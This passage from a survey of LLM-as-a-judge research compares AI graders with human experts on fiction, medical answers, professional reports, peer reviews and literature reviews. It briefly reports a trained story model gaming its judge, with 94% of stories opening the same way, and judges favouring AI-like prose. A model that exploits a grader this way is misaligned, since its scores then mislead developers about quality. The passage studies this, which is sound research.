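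A third result makes it harder to blame imitation alone. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used example critiques and LitBench pairs to train a judge that writes criteria for each request before choosing. It reached 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the best scalar model. The paper describes this figure as agreement with other companies' judges, but compares it with LitBench's own figures, which measure agreement with votes. The judge also used a newer base model, and the paper did not train a version without the criteria, so the criteria may not explain the gain.

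A judge that is more accurate on existing stories doesn't necessarily train a better writing model. When Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train story-writing models, the judges that gave only an answer, without reasoning, produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight comparisons. The rater was the large model that had supplied the answers, and it also judged without reasoning, so it may have favoured similar judges. A different judge preferred stories from the models trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one of the highly rated training runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A judge trained on readers' choices can evidently still reward formulaic writing, because it compares two stories at a time and can't detect that hundreds start the same way.

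### Learning from people's reasons

When a judge trained by reinforcement learning has only two choices, poor reasoning still leads to the right one about half the time, and the training then rewards that reasoning. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also rewarding the judge for making the points that a human critic would make.

Their training data contain 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 that record only which response people preferred. One model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good assessment should cover. Another checks the judge's assessment and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the assessment scores

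2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An assessment with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge receives this bonus only when its final choice is also correct, so a persuasive case for the wrong text earns no bonus.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | LitBench | LM Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct choices | 66.7% | 61.9% |
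| Direct training on preferred responses (DPO) | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

The LM Arena pairs are those from the Writing Quality Benchmark, where o3 scored 59.6%, the highest of the evaluators Chakrabarty and colleagues tested. EnGRICH's gain there is worthwhile. On LitBench, EnGRICH scored only 0.3 points higher than DPO, a much simpler method. It also scored well below the 78% of Fein and colleagues' specialized model, even though EnGRICH's training data included some LitBench stories.

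The critiques may be part of the reason. They came from HelpSteer3, a collection of comments on general chatbot answers, so the judge learned from comments on helpfulness rather than editors' comments on fiction. The bonus did improve the judge's reasons on those general tasks. It reduced the share of correct choices with an unreliable critique from 26% to 17%, according to GPT-5.5.

### Why experts approved 90% of a judge's scores

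Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much more positive result in *R²-Write*. They built a system that trains models to revise their own writing, and checked the judges that supply its feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each task, covering the information the response should include, and a general rubric on qualities such as fluency, completeness and creativity. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 then used these rubrics to score 100 responses, half creative writing and half reports. Three human experts reviewed the scores and the judges' reasons, and agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations overall and 89.3% of those for creative writing.

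These figures measure whether an expert finds a judge's evaluation acceptable, while WritingPreferenceBench measures whether a judge picks the text that people prefer. Suppose a judge gives two stories 7.3 and 7.1 out of 10. An expert could accept both scores and still prefer the second story. The judge would then have 100% approval and 0% accuracy on that pair. This case is realistic because one model wrote all 100 responses and the judges' average scores on the general rubric were all between 7.0 and 7.4.

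The procedure also made agreement easier. The experts saw each score and its justification before giving their opinion, and a plausible justification can make a doubtful score look right. Many of the task-specific criteria concerned whether a response contained certain information, which is easier to check than whether a story is moving. The study also has no baseline for guessing, which Liu and colleagues could have created by mixing in altered scores with equally fluent justifications and counting how many the experts approved.

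## Evidence from medical and professional writing

A judge can interpret a criterion correctly but lack the subject knowledge to tell whether a text meets it. Suppose a rubric for answers to patients requires a correct starting dose of sertraline, a common antidepressant. One answer gives 50 mg a day and another gives 200 mg. Adults with depression usually start on 50 mg, but a judge that lacks this information can't tell which answer is right.

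A doctor can supply the missing knowledge by rewriting the criterion as "names a starting dose of 50 mg a day". The judge then only has to look for that dose. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has a similar criterion for a report on the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for vaccines on capital markets. The report must state that a breach of the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Checking for that statement takes much less knowledge of finance than deciding whether the report covers the main risks.

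This works only for facts the expert anticipated. Patients with liver disease often need less than 50 mg, so a judge applying the rewritten criterion would fail a correct answer about one of them. An expert also can't list every dangerous mistake in advance, and a criterion such as "contains no harmful advice" still requires the judge to recognize harmful advice.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay readers

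Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested GPT-4 as a judge without expert-written criteria. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their fields. GPT-4 and ten lay readers per field also chose the better answers. In a second version, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to act as an expert.

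| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay readers | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay readers | 76% | 76% |

The judge agreed with lay readers more than with experts, as we would expect if it and lay readers lacked the same knowledge. Szymanski and colleagues instead suggest that this happened because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. The agreement figures fit both explanations. The sample is also small. All the judge's agreement figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each compares the judge with one combined verdict per question. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert improved its agreement with experts by only one question in each field.

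The experts' written reasons are better evidence that knowledge mattered. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked problems like these. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often wanted something short that would not overwhelm a client. This second difference is about standards, and a rubric could fix it by stating the preference.

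### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench's graders have criteria from physicians. To check how well a grader applies them, OpenAI released 29,511 judgments from 3,671 conversations, in which two to five physicians marked whether a response met a criterion. The judgments cover the benchmark's "consensus" criteria, which are broader than the ones physicians wrote for individual conversations.

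The usual measure here is *macro F1*. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as "met". Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the original grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. Both models therefore agree with a physician about as often as another physician does. They are also much stronger than the small judge that often kept its verdict in Bagaria and colleagues' reversal tests on HealthBench.

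*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, shares 52 cases with the physician-marked data. On the English versions of this smaller set, physicians scored higher than graders, at 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674.

A score of 0.672 also means the physicians often disagreed. When two graders pass the same share of items, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so 0.672 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that this disagreement lowers the grader's score more than any weakness in GPT-4.1 does. That is plausible, but it also means the test can't easily distinguish a grader with a physician's knowledge from one without it.

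Two graders can agree with physicians about equally often and still produce different scores. Gemma gave the same OpenAI model a score 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 gave it on the full benchmark, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hardest questions. The gap varied with the type of criterion, so *MeditronFO* concludes that subtracting a fixed number of points would not remove it.

### Noticing what an answer leaves out

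Detecting omissions is a hard test of subject knowledge because it requires knowing what a good answer would have included. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models check whether medical answers left out something a patient needed to stay safe. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training.

The first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers in which clinicians listed the omissions and rated how harmful each one was. The second has 1,281 answers from HealthBench. The HealthBench labels depend partly on another LLM judge, because GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the physicians' criteria. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them.

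DeLucia and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.50. With general rubrics, the judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. OpenBioLLM's AUC never exceeded 0.59, so its biomedical training gave it no advantage.

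When the judges used the physicians' criteria for each HealthBench question, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to create the labels. It still shows that all three judges applied the criteria much as GPT-4.1 did. They mostly couldn't work out for themselves what the answers should contain.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. GPT-5 Mini compared their reasons and found the same main concern in 24.6% of cases, some overlap in 45.2% and no overlap in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to stop and on conditions such as preeclampsia. The judge's points are sensible, so citing a different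 omission doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. But a developer who revised the answer using only the judge's comments would leave out the clinician's warning.

Judges evidently miss some omissions that they have the knowledge to catch. When judges using a simple three-point rubric passed answers that the clinician had found incomplete, their explanations showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77% of cases. This fell to 50% when the prompt included graded examples and told the judges to search for missing information. With the new prompt, however, they more often noticed an omission and then dismissed it as minor.

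*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also found that judges were lenient. Two clinicians and four LLM judges assessed whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter clinician passed 52% of them, and the LLM judges' pass rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. Averaging the four judges would not remove this difference, because all of them were more lenient than that clinician.

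### Chemistry, physics, finance and consulting

ProfBench tests whether judges can apply detailed criteria from experts in other fields. Thirty-eight specialists wrote 80 tasks that each call for a report of several pages, with 15 to 60 criteria per task. They marked reports from three AI models against the criteria, producing 7,347 verdicts. The judges saw one criterion and one report at a time, without the original task. The table gives macro F1 on a 0-to-100 scale for the half of the data that Wang and colleagues used to test judges.

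| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 73.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of more than 40 judges but fell well short of the experts. When two more specialists re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts, the kappa was 0.912, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 96. Experts can therefore apply these criteria very consistently.

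A lack of chemical knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the low scores in chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better in chemistry and finance than GPT-5, which knows far more about both subjects. GPT-5 led by 14 points in physics, and if knowledge were the main problem in chemistry, it should have had a clear lead there too. Judges may have needed to see the task, or the chemists may have followed marking conventions that the criteria don't state. The chemists may also have agreed with each other less than the other specialists did, but this can't be checked because Wang and colleagues give only one agreement figure for all four fields.

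### Why better work is harder to grade

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or preparing a sales presentation. Professionals compared AI work with a human expert's work without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%.

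Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human expert's. The automated grader did worse on work from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because GPT-5 gives higher grades to output like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for practical reasons, such as the grader's lack of internet access.

The two judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research assistants also agreed less on stronger systems. Their overall kappa was 0.53, but it fell from 0.65 for Grok, the weakest system, to 0.50 for OpenAI's product and 0.40 for Gemini, the strongest.

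Weak reports often omit a required point, which is easy to see. When a report is strong, it usually says something about the point, and the judge has to decide whether it says enough. The disagreements support this explanation. In 452 of 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash passed a criterion and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it, so the judges differed mainly in how much they required. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored Grok's reports an average of only 0.04 higher than Sonnet did, but it scored Gemini's 0.12 higher and OpenAI's 0.15 higher. The judges also disagreed more often on criteria that called for critical analysis (27.9%) than on criteria in general (21.5%).

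Kappa falls partly because strong reports pass most criteria, which raises chance agreement. Raw agreement was 82.9% for Grok and 75.4% for Gemini. If chance agreement had been the same for both, Gemini's kappa would have been about 0.50. The drop in raw agreement accounts for about 60% of the gap in kappa between the two systems, and the higher pass rate accounts for the rest.

Developers most need a grader to compare their best models, but one validated on weak work may be much less reliable on those models' output. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison had no human marks, however, so it can't show which judge was right.

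### Matching people without expertise

The most favourable evidence comes from RAND, a research institute. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using a language model to give marks on a scale. In the simplest, which they call the single-rubric method, the model receives the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one mark. The table shows the average difference between the model's marks and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

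| Material | GPT-4.1, single rubric | Weaker automated grader | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| Answers to specialist biology questions | 12.0% | – | 18.7% |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 34.6% | – |

On the DNA records and the harmful requests, the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the weaker automated graders, a small version of GPT-4.1 and the first version of the Prometheus judge model.

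The comparison with human graders was a small pilot. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology marked 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the human graders' on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not. Without the adjustment, the biology difference was 5.3 points and significant, so that result depends on how the analysis handles differences between the three graders. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

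These results are a good reason to use a model instead of untrained staff for similar marking, but they don't show that it can replace experts. Dev and colleagues don't report how much experts' marks differed on the same scale, so we can't tell whether another expert's error would be close to 12%. Szymanski and colleagues' results for lay readers suggest that the judge and the non-experts may also miss the same things.

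The biology test was also easier than it sounds. Doctoral-level biologists had written a scoring guide for each question, listing up to 22 items to look for, so both GPT-4.1 and the research assistants were using the experts' knowledge. Mistral-7B, a small model, had written all the answers. The test would have been harder with strong answers that made correct points missing from the guide.

### Detailed and broad rubrics

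Detailed rubrics helped most when experts supplied the details. In the RAND study, the models also marked each item in the biologists' guides separately. This reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 17.5% to 14.8% and GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, but both changes were within the margin of error. A weaker model may have trouble applying many items at once, which a stronger model can do.

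Dev and colleagues also had a language model break broad rubrics into smaller criteria, which usually made the marks less accurate. GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 11.9% to 15.5%, and GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. DeLucia and colleagues had models write a checklist for each MedExpert question, using physicians' criteria for similar questions as examples. Judges using these checklists scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. In both cases, the model added detail but not an expert's knowledge of the particular question. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared human and generated rubrics on general tasks.

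Broad criteria can also cause problems when grading doesn't depend on rare facts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It suggests that judges in an earlier mental health study agreed little with people because that study used a 10-point scale and criteria that weren't specific to a condition. According to *aipsy-judge* (2026), the best judge in the psychosis study reached a kappa of 0.75, and a panel of judges reached 0.74. The two studies differed in other ways, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement.

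More detailed rubrics don't always make experts agree. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians who marked the same 911 items agreed on 75.6% of them, a kappa of only 0.51. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that differences in rubric design explained just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in physicians' disagreement.

A rubric may also identify the right fact without specifying how many points it should earn. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the legal provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point because of the omission. Another considered the provision implicit and gave 7, and a third gave 8. Three LLM judges gave 5.5 or 6. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the missing provision as decisive but still gave 5.5. The rubric could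 set a maximum mark for answers that omit the provision, but the examiners would first have to agree on the maximum.

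## Evidence from scientific writing

A research project produces several kinds of text, each with its own standard. A related-work section must describe other papers accurately, a review comment should help authors improve their paper, and a revised paragraph should make the change the author asked for. The grading scales also differ, and graders often mark one text on several criteria. Researchers have built test data for four such tasks.

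| Task | What graders decide | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Related-work section | Whether citations are faithful, and whether and where the section states the new paper's contribution | Mostly met or unmet |
| Review comment | How actionable, specific, well supported and helpful it is | 1 to 5 |
| Revised paragraph | Whether it follows the instruction, whether it is acceptable, and which of two revisions is better | Yes or no, then a choice |
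| Novelty assessment | Whether two assessments of a paper reach the same verdict | Yes or no |

### Related-work sections

Şahinuç and colleagues (2025) separate the requirements that every related-work section must meet from the preferences that vary by author. Every section must cite all the supplied papers faithfully, invent none, and state the new paper's position. Authors differ on how long the section should be, how much space each cited paper deserves, and where to state the contribution.

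Their grading system, GREP, splits these criteria into small checks. To judge faithfulness, a language model reads one citation sentence alongside the title, abstract and introduction of the cited paper. To judge positioning, a model identifies where the draft states its contribution, and GREP then checks whether that location matches the author's preference. The model's task therefore stays the same when the preference changes, which avoids part of the problem of rubric adherence. The prompts also include an example of each possible outcome, with an explanation.

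Ten researchers in language processing and six in computer vision tested GREP. Each worked with two AI models on the same related-work section, gave both models feedback, and chose the better model on three criteria. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the researchers' choices, with language processing first and computer vision second.

| Evaluator | Faithfulness | Positioning | Following feedback |
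|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 41%, 44% | 53%, 28% | 28%, 44% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 53%, 44% | 63%, 39% | 47%, 39% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 66%, 67% | 63%, 50% | 50%, 67% |
| GREP with open models | 66%, 67% | 66%, 72% | 66%, 67% |
| GREP with OpenAI models | 78%, 72% | 75%, 72% | 69%, 67% |

GREP did best overall, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 32 comparisons in language processing and 18 in computer vision, so the difference between 67% and 72% in vision would be a single comparison. DeepSeek-GRM, a general reward model, matched the open version of GREP on faithfulness in both fields. GREP used different models, narrower questions and worked examples, and the test can't show which of these helped. Each expert shaped their own drafts, so the test also can't show how often a second expert would have agreed.

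In a preliminary test, Şahinuç and colleagues built 50 cases for each criterion and tried four models as graders. The models correctly identified where a section stated its contribution in 92% to 100% of cases, but judged faithfulness correctly in only 70% to 82%. They could therefore apply an unusual criterion easily once the prompt explained it, but still had trouble checking a claim against a scientific paper. The cases testing where the contribution appeared were probably clearer than real drafts, because GPT-4o had rewritten sections to follow one convention or the other.

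### Comments in peer reviews

Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, studied how useful review comments are to a paper's authors. Their dataset, RevUtil, contains 1,430 comments from machine learning and language processing conferences. Three annotators scored every comment on four criteria:

- **Actionability:** how far the comment tells the authors what to do.
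- **Grounding and specificity:** how clearly it identifies the part of the paper it concerns and what is wrong there.
- **Verifiability:** how well it supports any claim it makes. Annotators first decide whether it makes one.
- **Helpfulness:** how useful it is overall.

The table shows weighted kappa. Each model's figure is its average agreement with the three annotators.

| Grader | Actionability | Grounding | Verifiability | Helpfulness |
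|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.495 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4o | 0.397 | 0.517 | 0.150 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.311 | 0.271 | 0.177 | 0.247 |
| Selene, a tuned judge | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| Prometheus 2, a tuned judge | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.174 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for this task | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.474 |

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on grounding more than they agreed with one another, so its modest score probably reflects inconsistent labels as much as the judge's errors. The annotators disagreed about whether authors could tell which part of the paper was meant by vague comments such as "The method is only tested on two datasets."

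Problems with the labels are less likely to explain GPT-4o's low score on actionability. Sadallah and colleagues examined ten comments for which GPT-4o's actionability score was more than two points away from the majority score, even though its prompt included the definitions and 25 graded examples. GPT-4o had scored nine of the ten too low. It tended to treat reviewers' questions as vague, although the rubric counts a question as actionable if it directs the authors to clarify a specific point. GPT-4o needed only the rubric and the comment to apply this rule, with no further scientific knowledge. Ten large errors can't show how common this mistake is, but they are good evidence that a judge can misapply a written criterion.

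The trained Llama model's results support the same explanation. Its average kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.47 after training on about 9,000 comments that GPT-4o had scored with the help of graded examples. The model probably learned a lot about how to use the four scales from those scores, and little about machine learning.

Other researchers now use this model to evaluate reviews. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses it to track review quality across conferences. *ProReviewer* (2026) combines it with two general-purpose judges to grade AI-written reviews on criteria that include technical depth, which RevUtil's training data did not cover.

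### One criterion, two scales

A judge trained on RevUtil could go wrong even on a criterion with a familiar name. *RbtAct* (2026) also scores actionability from 1 to 5, but defines the levels differently. RevUtil gives a 4 to a comment that only implies an action but is concrete about it, while RbtAct gives a 2 when a comment implies a possible step without describing it. Two invented comments show the effect. (An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes.)

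| Comment | RevUtil | RbtAct |
|---|---|---|
| "The authors should add an ablation study." | 3: explicit but vague | 3: a concrete suggestion, but underspecified |
| "The main result comes from one random seed, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance." | 4: implied but concrete | 2: implied but not described |

On a plain reading of the two scales, the second comment scores higher under RevUtil and lower under RbtAct. *PRISM* (2026) uses a third scale, from 0 to 2, and gives separate marks for proposing a solution and for tone. An evaluator that has learned one meaning of "actionable" must stop applying it when grading on the other scales.

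Style can affect the scores too. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 LLM-based measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites of 674 reviews. The rewrites changed the wording but kept the meaning, yet most of the measures gave detectably different scores. A large test can detect tiny changes, so the paper also checked whether each measure's changes were small enough to ignore, and relatively few measures passed. This failure to separate content from presentation could occur even if the rubric never changed.

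### Revised paragraphs

*Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can assess edits to scientific papers. Six models revised 258 paragraphs, each under two instructions. Ten researchers then compared 1,548 pairs of revisions. They decided whether each revision followed the instruction, whether they would accept it in their own paper, and which of the two they preferred.

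LLM judges that compared the revisions directly matched the human choice 56.4% of the time. Random answers matched 33.4%, because ties were possible. The judges' accuracy depended on what separated the two revisions:

- **One followed the instruction and the other did not (530 pairs).** The judges were right 82.1% of the time.
- **Both followed it, but only one was acceptable (214 pairs).** Simple formulas that measure similarity to the author's own revision did better than the judges.
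- **Both were acceptable, but the researcher preferred one (575 pairs).** No method did well.

Some earlier studies found that judges do worse without a reference text, but here a reference made almost no difference. When the judges also saw the author's revision, their accuracy was 56.3%. Judges that scored each revision separately improved only from 43.6% to 45.7%. The author's revision evidently contained information that the similarity formulas could use, so the judges probably struggled because they used the reference poorly, rather than because they lacked one.

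The formulas are still poor graders on their own. Most of them scored the unedited original paragraph higher than any model's revision, because they reward text that stays close to the reference and authors usually leave much of a paragraph unchanged.

Noisy labels explain part of the difficulty in the last group. When two researchers judged the same pair, their kappa was 0.54 on following the instruction and 0.55 on acceptability, but only 0.33 on preference. The judges' difficulty with the middle group is harder to attribute to noise, because people agreed about acceptability as well as they did about following instructions. A newer model may do better on that group. When Şahinuç and colleagues (2026) turned this data into yes-or-no questions about single revisions, GPT-5.2 was right 82% of the time on whether a revision addressed the instruction and 78% on whether the revision carried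 out the instruction correctly.

### Novelty assessments

Judging whether a paper is new requires knowledge of earlier research, but the available novelty test, described earlier, does not. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of novelty assessments by people and by language models, and the test uses pairs of these summaries. An evaluator decides only whether the two assessments agree, which requires reading both summaries correctly but not knowing whether either is right.

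The task is difficult partly because mixed assessments must be labeled either novel or not novel. A reviewer might call a method incremental but its application to a new problem original. Şahinuç and colleagues found that some models gave too much weight to words such as "incremental" and overlooked explicit statements that the work was novel. More knowledge of the field would not correct this mistake, because it lies in how the models apply the criteria.

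The labels are not reliable enough to measure how often this happens. People labelled the verdicts in the human summaries, but GPT-5.1 inferred those in the AI summaries, so some reference answers may be wrong. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78%, which is only about three more correct pairs than it would have got by always answering "agree".

### Which answers do researchers prefer?

Larger studies have compared judges with researchers' overall preferences. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two AI-written answers with citations. Its test for judges, SciArena-Eval, contains 2,000 of these votes, 500 each from natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The test leaves out ties, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

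| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers' votes were fairly reliable. In a sample of 400, a second expert from a similar field agreed 82% of the time, and experts repeated 94% of their own choices after at least two weeks, so noise in the votes can't explain most of o3's shortfall. The gap between 82% and 94% also suggests that experts differ in what they value and don't just vote carelessly.

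SciArena-Eval has no rubric, so it can't show that changing rubrics caused the judges' errors. The judge sees only a question and two answers and picks the better one. Missing information is a more likely cause of the errors. Voters favoured answers whose citations supported their claims and marked down answers with irrelevant or contradictory citations, but the judge can't look up the cited papers.

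### Single comparisons and whole rankings

An accuracy of 65% may be too low for choosing between two drafts but still good enough for ranking the systems that wrote them. Suppose experts compare literature reviews by systems A and B and prefer A's on 70% of topics. A judge agrees with them on only 60% of topics, whichever system they preferred. It then chooses A on 60% of the topics that A won and 40% of those that B won:

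0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%.

The judge is wrong on two topics in five but still puts A first. In general, if the experts prefer A on a share p of topics and the judge's accuracy is q, it will choose A on a share of

½ + 2(q − ½)(p − ½).

This is more than half whenever p and q are both more than half. With 100 topics, the judge in the example has about a three in four chance of ranking A first, and with 1,000 topics, over 99%. The errors cancel because they don't favour either system. But if the judge is biased against A's style, adding topics only makes it more likely to rank A too low.

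Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, found both patterns in one test. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared literature reviews on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. Qwen3 235B, an open model from 2025, judged 500 of the same comparisons. It scored 60.6% on overall usefulness, with half credit for each comparison the experts left undecided.

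| Author of the review | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

The judge ranked the nine AI systems almost as the experts did, swapping only two pairs of neighbours, for a rank correlation of 0.97. But it put the human reviews eighth, while the experts put them first and preferred them to AI reviews in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. Including the human reviews lowers the correlation to 0.64. (The paper reports 0.467, which doesn't match its published ratings.) A developer could have used this judge to compare AI systems with each other, but it would have badly misled them about whether the systems had caught up with human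 reviewers. GPT-4o showed a similar preference for AI prose in creative writing.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) also measured how often experts agreed with one another. On overall usefulness, experts agreed 86% of the time, far more often than the judge agreed with them. On support for claims and suggestions for research, however, experts agreed only 56% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 55% and 62% of the time, so there is no sign that it did worse than another expert would have. The rates of agreement between experts are all multiples of one thirty-sixth, so they probably come from a few dozen comparisons at most.

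Newer judges were better at ranking the systems. On overall usefulness, the correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rose to 0.95 and 0.98 when the prompt also included relevant past comparisons, the experts' verdicts on them, and research suggestions from human-written reviews. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.79, but only to 0.63 when the examples were random.

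The examples could have produced much of this improvement by teaching the judges to recognize and favour human reviews, without teaching them to assess structure or research ideas. Moving the human reviews from eighth place to first in Qwen's original ranking would alone raise its correlation from 0.64 to 0.98. Reporting the correlation for only the AI systems, with and without the examples, would help to settle this.

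### Rubric, knowledge or noisy labels?

We can test whether a judge's errors come from missing knowledge by supplying that knowledge. Sadallah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full paper along with each of 100 review comments. Its scores moved closer to the annotators' on verifiability but further away on the other three criteria. Lack of access to the paper may therefore explain some errors on verifiability, but probably not the errors on actionability. A long paper can also distract a model from the comment it is grading, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

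Another way is to grade scientific accuracy separately. A review comment can explain clearly and in detail how to fix a flaw that the paper doesn't have, and a judge could correctly call it actionable. *ActReview* (2026) therefore had two annotators assess whether each weakness named in AI-written reviews was really in the paper and whether the proposed fix was scientifically sound, separately from how useful the advice was for revising. The annotators agreed exactly on 81% of the marks for weaknesses and 76% of the marks for fixes. Researchers could use labels like these to check whether a judge misreads the rubric or the science.

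GPT-4o's treatment of reviewers' questions is the clearest rubric failure in these studies, because the prompt stated the rule that GPT-4o broke. The misreading of mixed novelty assessments also looks like a rubric failure, though the evidence is weaker. In the related-work and SciArena tests, the errors could instead have come from poor understanding of the cited papers. The grounding scores and the preferences between acceptable revisions are limited as evidence because their labels are noisy.

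Even in the clear case, the judge fails under a single rubric, so the case doesn't show that changing the rubric causes failure. Testing that would require annotators to mark the same review comments under both RevUtil's and RbtAct's definitions of actionability. If people's marks changed with the definition and a judge's did not, missing knowledge or noisy labels would be unlikely to explain the judge's failure.

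## Training judges to work from a rubric they have not seen

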